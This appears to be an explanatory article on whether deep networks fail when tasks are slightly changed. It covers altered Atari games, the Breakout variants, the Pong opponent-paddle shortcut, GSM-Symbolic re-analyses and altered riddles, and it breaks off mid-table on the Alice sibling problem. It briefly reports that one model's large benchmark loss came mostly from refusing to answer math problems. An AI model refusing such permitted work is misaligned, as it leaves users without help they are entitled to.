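# Do deep networks break when a task changes slightly, and does that show a gap with general intelligence?

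## What counts as a small change in a task, and why would failing under it matter?

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does with an input. Since about 2012, such networks have matched or beaten people at many tasks, including some kinds of object recognition and many video games. But a network that has mastered a task can fail when someone changes the task in a way that a person would hardly notice. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small change in a task the network had already mastered. Some researchers regard it as evidence that deep learning lacks something required for general intelligence, which is roughly the flexibility with which people handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems.

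### How a network learns

Engineers train a network on examples. In *Deep Learning*, a critique of the field, the psychologist Marcus (2018) uses handwritten digits as a typical case. Each input is an image labeled with its digit. The network produces an answer, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the weights shift slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the network labels its training images correctly and, if training went well, new images too.

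How new a case is depends on the training distribution, which is the range of cases the network learned from and how often each kind occurred. Testers usually hold back part of the data and score the network on it. If the data are handwritten digits, the network has never met the held-back ones, but the same sort of people wrote them with the same sort of pens, so the test measures success on fresh cases from the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases met in training and those met afterwards, such as digits written in chalk or digits from a country where people cross their sevens. A network may do very well on the held-back digits and badly on the chalk ones. According to the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers have frequently found that success within the training distribution is a poor guide to success on harder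 tests of this sort.

A small experiment that Marcus ran in 1997 illustrates the difference. He trained simple networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly repeated even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, they output 14. Every even binary number ends in zero, so the examples fitted both "repeat the number" and "repeat the number, but always end in zero". Only a test outside the training distribution could show which rule the networks had learned.

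Game-playing networks usually learn without labels, by reinforcement learning. A program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards, and adjusts how it chooses actions to collect more reward. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015. It took the pixels on the screen as input and the game score as reward, and it reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that much research in the field tested agents on exactly the game they had trained on, so a high score did not even show success on fresh cases. Their survey covers zero-shot tests, in which the agent faces a new variant without any training on it.

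Language models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a model answers, it draws on both the knowledge stored in its weights and the information in the prompt (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024, *Too Big to Fool*). The idea of a distribution shift is harder to apply to these models because their training text is so broad, and companies disclose so little of it, that an outsider can seldom be sure whether a given question is new to the model.

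### Four kinds of small change

A small change here means one that alters a task's wording, numbers, layout, rules or goal while barely changing what must be understood to do it. Such changes differ considerably in what they require.

The mildest changes restate the same problem with different words, names or numbers. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) made such changes to problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. On a set of 518 problems, renaming the variables lowered the scores of 18 language models by an average of 2.71 percentage points, while rewriting the core of each problem lowered them by 12.08.

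Other changes alter a detail that the answer depends on. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick solution, because Monday is three days after Friday. The paper alters 30 riddles in this way. Nine language models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly and 50.7% of the altered versions, mostly because they still answered as if there were a trick.

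A task's rules or goal can change while everything on the screen or page stays the same. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked readers to imagine playing the Atari game Frostbite with a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. For language models, the usual version is a counterfactual task, which replaces one rule of a familiar task, as when addition is done in base 9.

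The last kind of change makes the task easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of Atari games altered by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice floes, they lined the floes up and held them still. A DQN agent that had scored 5,431 on ordinary Frostbite scored 198 on this version. Simplifications are especially informative because a harder task can't explain the drop in score.

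Other changes often do make a task harder, which can excuse a failure. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple alterations of mathematics problems, which the original method still solves, from hard ones, where that method fails and more difficult mathematics is needed. The two kinds can look much the same on the page, and editing three words can produce either. Judging the size of a change therefore requires an argument about what a solver must understand, as well as a count of edits.

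Small changes in a task differ from inputs designed to fool a network. Marcus lists several such inputs, including lightly defaced stop signs that a network mistook for speed limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle that it mistook for a rifle. The designer searches for an alteration that produces an error, so finding one shows that a weak spot exists but is little evidence of how often ordinary changes would cause errors. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For a comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues picked 15 altered games on which most of their agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to keep doing well.

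The other is variation from run to run. Training starts from random weights, and two runs of the same method can produce very different results. The 2018 blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* cites researcher Alex Irpan's estimate that even reinforcement learning methods that work end up with a poor solution in 20 or 30% of runs, and that these runs differ from the good ones only in their random starting point. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. For this reason, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model every riddle ten times, and Blüml and colleagues ran 30 games for each agent and variant.

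### Measuring the loss

Brittleness can be measured by the absolute drop, which is the score on the original task minus the score on the variant. The relative drop divides that difference by the original score. Samsami and colleagues prefer the relative drop because they think a fall from 80% to 75% matters less than a fall from 60% to 55%. The absolute drop is five points in both cases, but the relative drop is 6.25% in the first and 8.33% in the second.

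The two measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. Blüml and colleagues removed the mountains from the background of StarGunner, a shooting game, and tested DQN and C51. C51 is a related method that predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single expected score.

| Agent | Original game | Without mountains | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59,269 | 50,838 | 8,431 | 14.2% |
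| C51 | 31,894 | 24,688 | 7,206 | 22.6% |

DQN lost more points, but C51 lost a larger share of what it had. (The confidence intervals around C51's two scores overlap widely, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they establish that C51 is the more brittle.)

Relative drops have a flaw of their own, which is that part of any score may be luck. Suppose a model falls from 85% to 55% on questions with four options, where guessing earns 25%. It has lost about a third of its score but half of its advantage over guessing. Blüml and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a player that presses buttons at random. Where O and V are the agent's scores on the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are the random player's scores on the same two games, their measure is

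change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

A change of zero means that the agent kept its whole advantage over random play. At −100% it has none left.

However a drop in performance is calculated, it can't be interpreted without a baseline on the original task. A random player loses nothing when the game changes, as Kirk and colleagues observe, but nobody would call it robust. A model must first do a task well before failure on a changed version can show that it is brittle. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) builds this requirement into its definition by counting only problems that a model solved every time in their original form. It then takes the largest drop across seven kinds of rewrite, and labels the model's success on a problem "robust" if that drop is at most 10 percentage points and "spurious" if it is 25 or more. This is stricter than averaging over rewrites, though the largest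 of seven noisy drops will also partly reflect bad luck.

A human score on the variant matters just as much, because without one a drop may only mean that the variant is harder. Fascendini and colleagues gave the altered riddles to 100 adults, who answered 80.5% of them correctly, compared with 50.5% of the original riddles. By contrast, when Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, human players' scores also fell, although by less than the agents' scores. The agents' drop on that game therefore reflects both brittleness and a maze that was harder for everyone.

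The human baseline in the riddle study needs careful interpretation because the participants had not mastered the original riddles as the models had. The researchers discarded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, whereas some models, given the first 40% of a riddle, could continue many of them almost word for word. The comparison shows that the altered riddles are easy for people, but not how someone who knows the old riddle by heart would respond to the new one. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that current systems can use before replying.

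Even a large drop with good baselines may have a cause other than poor reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) put competition mathematics problems through 13 transformations of the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Most of that 52% loss came from refusals to answer, which are a fault but not a failure of mathematical reasoning.

### The argument from brittleness

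The argument connecting brittleness with general intelligence took its modern form in two papers. In a 2017 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Lake and colleagues based much of their case on Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes while avoiding bears and birds. DQN, a deep network, trained on about 924 hours of play, while a professional gamer practised for about two hours. DQN still reached less than 10% of the gamer's score, although later versions reached 96%.

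Lake and colleagues thought that people would remain strikingly more flexible than DQN even where their scores were close. Someone who has played for a few minutes can take up almost any new goal, such as beating a friend by a narrow margin, touching every floe exactly once, or finishing each level at the last possible moment. The researchers wrote that DQN could not do this without retraining, and that changing the goal, or even just the colours of objects, would have "devastating consequences" for its performance. They reported no experiment to test this. Their prediction about goals follows almost directly from DQN's design, since the network maps pixels to actions that serve one particular score and has no input for a new goal. Their prediction about colours was a conjecture that others could test.

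Lake and colleagues explained that people build models of how a situation works, including its objects, causes and aims, and can use such a model for many purposes, while the networks of the time mainly recognised patterns. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects and games, and DQN starts from nothing, so the two are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, because machines meant to think like people must face the tasks that people face, and start with prior knowledge as people do. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the problem is neural networks in general or how little these particular networks had learned beforehand. Lake and colleagues expected that future networks might acquire the missing abilities.

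Marcus cited tests of trained agents on slightly altered games, including a version of Breakout with the paddle at a different height. He concluded that an agent that seems to have discovered tunnelling through a wall has no concept of a wall. He also cited a reading test on which the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. He thought most such failures happened because deep networks cannot generalise beyond the space of their training examples, and that this was the main reason artificial general intelligence would need other methods too. He still wanted to use deep learning, but as one tool among several.

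Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but the reasoning they share, carried through to Marcus's conclusion, runs roughly as follows:

1. A network that has mastered a task fails a slightly altered variant of it.
2. A person who had mastered the original would not fail the variant.
3. The alteration leaves intact what must be understood in order to do the task.
4. So the network lacked that understanding, or lacked the ability to adapt to the change.
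5. General intelligence requires both, so the network lacks something that general intelligence requires.

The argument is still in use. Blüml and colleagues state its conclusion in their paper's title, but a footnote restricts "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplifications of the kind they tested. This restriction makes the fifth step true by definition and the conclusion much narrower than the title suggests.

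The "or" in the fourth step matters because understanding concerns what the network had learned before the change, while adaptation concerns what it can do afterward. François Chollet's later definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, emphasizes adaptation. In a zero-shot test, an agent with frozen weights (fixed learned parameters) cannot learn from practice by changing them. The people in the HackAtari study, however, played each altered game for fifteen minutes and could learn as they played.

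## Do game-playing networks fail when the game is slightly changed?

Most of the game-playing networks that researchers have tested lose much of their score after at least some small changes to a game, including changes that make it easier. The size of the loss depends heavily on which change the researchers make and how the game is presented to the network. The argument from brittleness assumes that the network had mastered the original game and that a person in its position would have coped with the new one, but experiments vary in how well they establish this.

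### Breakout with a raised paddle

The Breakout test that Marcus cited came from Vicarious, an AI company. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick broken. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) changed the layout while the ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. They raised the paddle by a few pixels. They put a wall in the middle of the screen, so that the player had to aim around it. In a "random target" variant, a group of bricks vanished whenever the ball hit any of them and reappeared somewhere else. A juggling variant had no bricks, only three balls, launched so that a perfect player could keep all of them in play.

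A fifth variant tested whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours, placed at random, lost one. In the test, the bricks that earned points filled one half of the wall and those that lost points filled the other. An agent that had learned which colours earn points should have aimed for the half containing them.

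The deep network in the comparison was trained with A3C, a method that runs many copies of an agent at once and pools their experience. Like DQN, it learns which action to take for a given picture. The company's own program, the Schema Network, learns what causes what and uses that to work out its actions as it plays.

A Schema Network starts from a list of entities, which in this experiment were the pixels of the balls, bricks, walls and paddle. Each entity has attributes that are either present or absent, such as being part of the ball. The program learns rules, called schemas, that use the attributes of an entity and its near neighbours, and sometimes an action, to predict what will happen one step later. For example, a schema might predict a point when the ball is next to a brick of a certain colour. A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, and the network predicts an event if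 at least one schema does. If no schema predicts a movement, the network predicts that the object will stay where it is. Because the conditions refer to neighbouring objects rather than positions on the screen, a rule learned in one place applies everywhere.

To choose its schemas, the program looks for a short list that predicts the recorded play correctly. It tries to minimise

(1/D) · |y − f_W(X)| + C · |W|

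Here X records which conditions held in each of D cases, and y records whether the event followed. W is a table of ones and zeros that shows which conditions belong to which schema, and f_W(X) is the resulting prediction. The first term is the share of predictions that are wrong. The second term penalizes each condition in use, and a larger C makes that penalty larger. Finding the exact minimum is impractical except in very small games, so the program adds one schema at a time. It keeps a schema only if, in the recorded play, the schema never predicts the event when it did not happen and correctly predicts it in cases the earlier schemas missed.

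The program plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would cause it. It first searches a fixed number of steps ahead for rewards that may be within reach. It picks the earliest one, assumes that it will happen, and searches back through the schemas for a chain of events and actions that leads from the present to that reward. If it finds no such chain, it tries another reward. It then adjusts the plan to avoid as many penalties as it can, acts, and starts again. Raising the paddle leaves all the schemas true, so the program can make a new plan without learning anything new.

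The average scores were as follows, all without any practice on the variant:

| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Half-negative bricks | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

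The Schema Network scored higher than A3C on every variant. But the table can't show that A3C was brittle, because Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on standard Breakout. There is reason to doubt that A3C had mastered the game, since it had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million usual for Atari agents. An agent that had barely learned to play would also do badly with a raised paddle. A3C's results with the raised paddle varied widely, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 20 points. That average covers only the best two of five training runs, which favoured A3C.

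The half-negative bricks are a better test in this respect because both systems had trained until they stopped improving. In this test, the version of A3C with object information scored 4.22 points less than the Schema Network, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either system's scores.

The researchers gave A3C 34 extra image layers that marked the pixels belonging to bricks, balls, walls and each part of the paddle. It still did poorly, which suggests that it didn't fail only because it could not pick out the objects. The comparison was still uneven, because the designers had built into the Schema Network the assumption that the same rules hold at every position, and A3C had to learn this from examples. The Schema Network also had an easy world to model, in which nothing happened by chance and every object was fully visible, and the researchers removed contradictory cases from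 the data before learning began.

The experiment is good evidence that a program that learns causes and uses them to plan can transfer its knowledge across these variants. It is much weaker evidence for the claim Marcus drew from it, which was about agents that were already skilled at Breakout.

### Making the game easier

Later studies used agents with far more training. According to Blüml and colleagues, Farebrother and colleagues found in 2018 that DQN agents could not cope with more complex versions of the games they had trained on. This result is hard to interpret because the agents may have understood the original games but lacked a skill that only the new versions required.

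Added difficulty can't explain failure on a simplified game. If an agent plays the original well because it has learned what the game requires, it already has everything it needs for an easier version. If it then fails, its earlier success must have depended on something that the change removed. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if human scores stay level or rise.

The first version of their HackAtari collection, which *HackAtari* (2024) describes, had 50 variations on 16 games. A year later, the collection had more than 224 variations on 33 games. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey, one variation removes the monkeys that punch her and throw coconuts. In Space Invaders, another moves the player's protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often fail to notice. In a variation of River Raid, a flying game, the agent can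 shoot only when it has no other way to avoid an obstacle.

Some of these variants are cleaner tests than others. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so a version without monkeys is safer but also offers fewer points. The same is true of River Raid with most of the shooting taken away. A lower score on these variants could partly reflect there being fewer points to earn. Subtracting a random player's score only partly corrects for this, because a random player collects few of those points in either version. Freeway with the cars stopped doesn't have this problem, because the only way to score is to cross the road, and crossing has become trivial.

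### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest case of agents learning the wrong thing comes from Pong. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer opponent always moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Agents trained on Pong learned to position their own paddle partly by watching the opponent's.

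The agents' ordinary play did not reveal this. Researchers often inspect a network with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect its decisions. For Pong agents, the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were following the game. But it did not show how the network used that information.

To find out, Blüml and colleagues changed how the opponent moved. They read the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory to detect when it was travelling towards the agent. While it was, they kept overwriting the opponent's height with its previous value, so its paddle stood still until the ball headed back. The ball and the agent's own paddle worked as before, and a motionless opponent is no harder to play against, but the agents began to miss the ball.

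In a related test, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (October 2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that receive a list of objects with their positions and velocities instead of a picture. They then deleted the opponent's paddle from the list in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Two agents that received each object's position on the screen fell from 18 to −20 and from 18 to −19. Of two others that received positions measured from their own paddle, one went from 13 to 14 and the other stayed at 18.

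All four agents had trained against the same predictable opponent, so each could have used the shortcut, but only two came to depend on it. An agent whose input includes how far the ball is above its own paddle already has the quantity it needs, so it has less use for a substitute. The failure in Pong therefore depends both on training a network by reinforcement on a single game and on how the game is described to the network.

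### How agents and people did

Blüml and colleagues tested five deep agents, including DQN, and three kinds of agent that work with objects. Other researchers had published almost all of the deep agents. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score.

IMPALA held up best of the deep agents. It comes from a system for training on many machines at once and has a more elaborate network than the others. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, but stayed above human level on average over the larger set of variations. This was possible because it began so far above human level on some games that it could lose much of its score and still be ahead.

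The researchers took "human level" from published scores of expert players on the original games, so it is not what experts would score on the variants. The average is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting it, but also leaves out the worst collapses.

Object-based agents lost less performance than most. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%. They choose actions based on named objects and the relations between them, in a form that people can inspect. The researchers concluded that changing an agent's architecture improves its robustness more than changing its learning algorithm.

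Human scores, by contrast, rose on 13 of the 15 games. The participants were 18 to 73 years old and came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform for studies. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for a score for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any video game and so reveal little about adapting from one version to the next. They give the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The correct figure is probably 128, because an appendix reports that 160 people took part and 128 remained after exclusions. That is eight or nine people per game, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

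Some of the rise in human scores may be due to ordinary practice. Everyone played the original before the variant, and most had known the game for fifteen minutes when they played the original, so they were probably still improving when they reached the variant. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the rise came from practice.

The other limitation is that many participants were not good at the games. In Pong, people lost the original by an average of 15.19 points and the variant, in which the opponent stands still, by 12.2. The comparison is therefore between agents that played the original very well but did badly on the variant and people who played both versions poorly. It is reasonable to think a skilled human player would beat a motionless opponent, but the reason to think so is common sense about Pong more than the data.

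IMPALA's heavy losses on 10 of these 15 variants show that well-trained agents can fail badly on easy variants. But the researchers picked these variants partly because the agents failed on them, so the results don't show how often a typical small change would cause such failures.

### Fifteen minutes of learning against none

The most serious objection to the comparison is that people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' weights were frozen. Many networks of this kind also have almost no memory. The Atari agents in the 2026 studies receive only the last four frames, so they can't detect that a strategy has just failed ten times in a row, whereas a person who kept losing in the same way would try something else.

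The human results don't show how much this mattered, because each person's score covers the whole 15 minutes. Any early failures would have lowered that score, so it doesn't only reflect how people played after learning. But without separate scores for the first minute or the first life, we can't tell how well people played before they had learned anything.

The strength of the objection depends on the variant. Anyone would need some time to learn a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so a fair comparison would let the agent learn it too. But people don't need to learn anything new to cross a road where no cars move, or to play Space Invaders with the shields a pixel to the right. If an agent fails on changes like these, people's time to study the new game can't explain the difference. The objection therefore weakens the general comparison between agents and people, but it barely affects the cases that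 best support the claim that agents rely on shortcuts.

Another way to answer the objection is to let the agents train on the variant, but one would have to decide how much training is fair. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 15 minutes of play is 54,000 frames, whereas the agents learned the original from 200 million.

In a small experiment, Kansky and colleagues tested whether practice on a changed game helps Progressive Networks, which keep a trained network fixed and add a new one that can use what the first has learned. The networks trained on Breakout for 100,000 frames, then for 45,000 more on the variant with a wall in the middle. They improved only slowly on the variant, while the Schema Network played it well from the start. This suggests that a reasonable amount of practice would not have been enough for deep agents of that period to adapt, though these networks, like the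 others in the study, had very little training.

The objection does change what one can conclude. The agents' scores on the variants reflect only their stored strategies, whereas people's scores reflect both what they had understood and how they adapted, and the study cannot separate the two.

### It depends which change, and to what

Two studies from October 2026 reproduced the basic finding but also complicated it. Both come from the Darmstadt group that built HackAtari, so independent confirmation is still missing.

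Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch, which let them change rules and graphics that the old method of overwriting memory could not alter. They trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the original versions of 15 games and then tested them on altered ones. Scores fell on most of the variations and rarely rose. On several games, replacing the pictures of the objects lowered scores even though the gameplay was unchanged. The study included no human players.

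Delfosse and colleagues also describe an even smaller change, between the original games and their own close imitations. Agents learn both versions at much the same rate and even discover the same shortcuts. But the researchers write that an agent trained on one version cannot simply be moved to the other, because slight differences in the programming or in how the computer generates random numbers are enough to disrupt its play. They also warn that some of their variations are poor tests of generalisation, because a variation may change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret.

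The complication comes from Derstroff and colleagues, who trained five agents with PPO for 40 million frames on each of 13 games and tested them on two kinds of change. The first was a set of HackAtari variations on ten of the games. The second shifted the whole picture slightly within its empty border, so nothing was cut off. The table shows the loss in average performance. The architectures included a transformer, which can process a set of objects in any order, and a simpler network that takes them in fixed slots.

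| What the agent receives | Loss on HackAtari variations | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Objects by screen position, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Objects by screen position, transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Objects by relative position, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Objects by relative position, transformer | 4% | about 1% |

The pixel agent looks robust in the HackAtari column but is the most brittle of the five in the other column. A person would hardly notice the shift tested there, but the agent's score fell from 17 to −19 in Pong and from 205 to 9 in Breakout. Its brittleness depends so heavily on the choice of test that no single number could describe it.

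The 7% figure is also an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest results, so it almost hides the large losses on a few games. On seven of the ten variations, the pixel agent lost a tenth of its score or less, and on some of these it gained. On Space Invaders it lost about 15%. But its score fell from 3,907 to 466 with a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and from 285 to 46 with the ice floes in Frostbite lined up. The original Frostbite score was so low that the agent can hardly have mastered the game.

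These results also partly disagree with the earlier ones. Blüml and colleagues had named crossing a road without moving traffic as a simple task at which agents fail, but the pixel agent scored 32 on Freeway with both moving and stationary cars. The two object-based agents that used screen positions did fail when the cars were stationary, dropping from 31 to 8 and from 31 to 0. The studies trained their agents for different lengths of time and may have parked the cars differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The disagreement is a reason not to treat any one of these failures as typical of deep networks.

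Agents don't always do better when they receive objects instead of pixels. In the 2025 study, object-based agents lost less performance than others, but in this one, the agents that received objects by screen position lost far more on the HackAtari variations than the agent that saw only pixels. Measuring positions from the player helped. If everything on the screen moves ten pixels to the right, each object's distance from the player stays the same, so the agent's input doesn't change. Schema Networks succeeded in Breakout partly for a similar reason, as their rules refer to an object's neighbours and never to its place on the screen.

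This is limited evidence of understanding, because an agent that gets identical input before and after a change doesn't have to adapt to it. The designers recognised in advance that absolute position was irrelevant and removed it from the input. They also had to choose the reference point by hand. In a simple game of tag they built, an agent given positions relative to itself made 22.4 catches per episode, while one given positions relative to an irrelevant moving object made 0.7.

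Derstroff and colleagues also shuffled the order of the objects in the list that the agents took as input, a change no human player could see. Agents with the simple network lost between 85 and 93% of their performance, while the transformers lost nothing. How large a change is depends on how a system takes in the game, and the agents with the simple network relied on the order of the list as well as on details like the position of the ball.

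### Language models that play altered games

Language models, by contrast, have been trained on text about many games before they play one, and they receive the rules in words. Their weights are also usually frozen during a test, but they can still learn somewhat from practice if the harness (the software that controls what a model sees and remembers) includes a record of earlier play in the prompt.

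So far, disguising a familiar game seems to hurt language models' performance less than comparable changes hurt that of Atari agents. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe in several ways without changing its structure. The mildest version replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. Each model played 100 games of every version. Scores stayed largely the same, and the drops that did occur followed no pattern across models and disguises. In their written reasoning, the models often recognized the game from its rules, though much less often when the disguise was heavy. They also reasoned at greater length with the harder disguises, apparently to translate the position into a form they could play.

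A model that recognises tic-tac-toe in disguise may still play well by reasoning about the game or by recalling positions and strategies from its training text, and the experiment can't rule out recall. Some models also had little room to get worse when a game was disguised, because they already played the usual version badly. The cheaper and mid-range models played imperfectly even at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and the strongest tier already failed at Connect Four.

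*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested only whether four models could follow the rules of a game, with no strategy involved. The models were given games written in a formal language and had to list the legal moves or predict the position one or more moves later. Some versions obscured the wording of the game definitions to check whether the models relied on familiar terms or on having seen the game before. Three of the four models did well in most conditions. Their accuracy fell as they had to predict further ahead, and their errors included using rules that the game did not contain. All four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best systems.

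Models do show a weakness when they must discover the rules by playing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) consists of new text-based games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or counterintuitive. In half of them, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay fixed, much like the changes that made the Breakout and Atari agents fail. These changes can slow learning in agents built on language models, even though what they need to learn is the same. Some agents discovered the rules but still failed to turn them into a good strategy. Agents often learned more when they kept the full record of their play than when they condensed it into rules or advice, because they could return to the original evidence after drawing a wrong conclusion. The frozen Atari agents had no such record and no way to use one.

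## Do language models fail when an easy problem is reworded or renumbered?

Language models lose accuracy when someone rewords or renumbers an easy problem, but the best current models lose much less than the well-known results of 2024 suggested. Some of the early losses were within the range of chance or came from flawed variants of the problems, while others were large and real. The leading models of late 2026 answer nearly all simple questions correctly, and most of the remaining errors across models come from misreading pictures.

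### School problems turned into templates

The best-known test is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. It is based on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), the Apple researchers turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems that could be solved by the same steps as the originals. One aim was to check whether models had seen the originals during training, since a memorised answer is useless once the numbers change. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new problems.

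In another version, the researchers added a clause that contained a number but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell far more, by up to 65%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers suggested that language models do not reason logically, and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

The first result looks weaker after closer statistical analysis. If a model gets 80% of such problems right, its score on the 100 originals has a standard error of four percentage points, so that score could easily be a few points too high or too low. The 5,000 variants also provide less evidence than 5,000 separate problems would, because a model that can't solve one version of a problem will probably fail many of the other 49.

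Długosz and colleagues dealt with both difficulties when they repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 models. For each model, they estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · Variant + u

Here Variant is 1 for a renumbered problem and 0 for an original. The term u takes a different value for each template, so some templates can be harder than others in every version. The effect of renumbering is b. The researchers estimated it 2,000 times for each model, drawing a new random selection of templates each time, to see how much the result depended on which templates were in the test.

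Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Chance would produce about one such result, so some of the changes are probably real. The other 12 models may not be robust either, because a test based on 100 templates can miss a drop of a few points.

The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had reported otherwise. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so 5 and 20 give a total of 2, while 50 and 200 give 4. After they controlled for these totals, renumbering no longer had a significant effect in half of the eight models. Harder arithmetic, rather than poorer understanding of the problems, may explain why those models did worse.

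The researchers then changed the format of the worked examples before each problem. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant in any of four new formats. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, still did worse on the renumbered problems when it wrote its solution in words, but not when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer. Its weakness therefore seems to have been arithmetic. The study didn't test OpenAI's models or the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't affect the most dramatic finding. But it supports the complaint in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post written in November 2024, that claims about loosely defined concepts such as reasoning need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

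Many of the clauses meant to be irrelevant may not be. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about a re-run in March 2026, gives the example of a problem which mentions that some of the apricots on a tree are unusually small. A reader might reasonably think this detail is there because the small apricots should be left out of the count.

Apple had not released these problems, so the re-run used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were reclassified from three points to two, which could well change his total. In a typical clause that it kept, a worker had taken unpaid leave in February, but the problem was about a later month.

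With all 945 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the large drops. With only the 117 clauses that passed the audit, their scores fell by zero to two percentage points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because Apple had tested the same version, so progress since 2024 can't explain why its drop disappeared.

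This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but a language model decided which clauses were plainly irrelevant. It may therefore have removed the clauses that confuse language models, including some that people would have easily ignored. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, although the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The best way to find out which clauses were misleading would be to test people on all 945 problems.

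### Alice's brother

One small problem produced much larger swings, and chance can't explain them. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's sisters and Alice herself. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, gave language models four versions:

| Version | Alice has | Correct answer |
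|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

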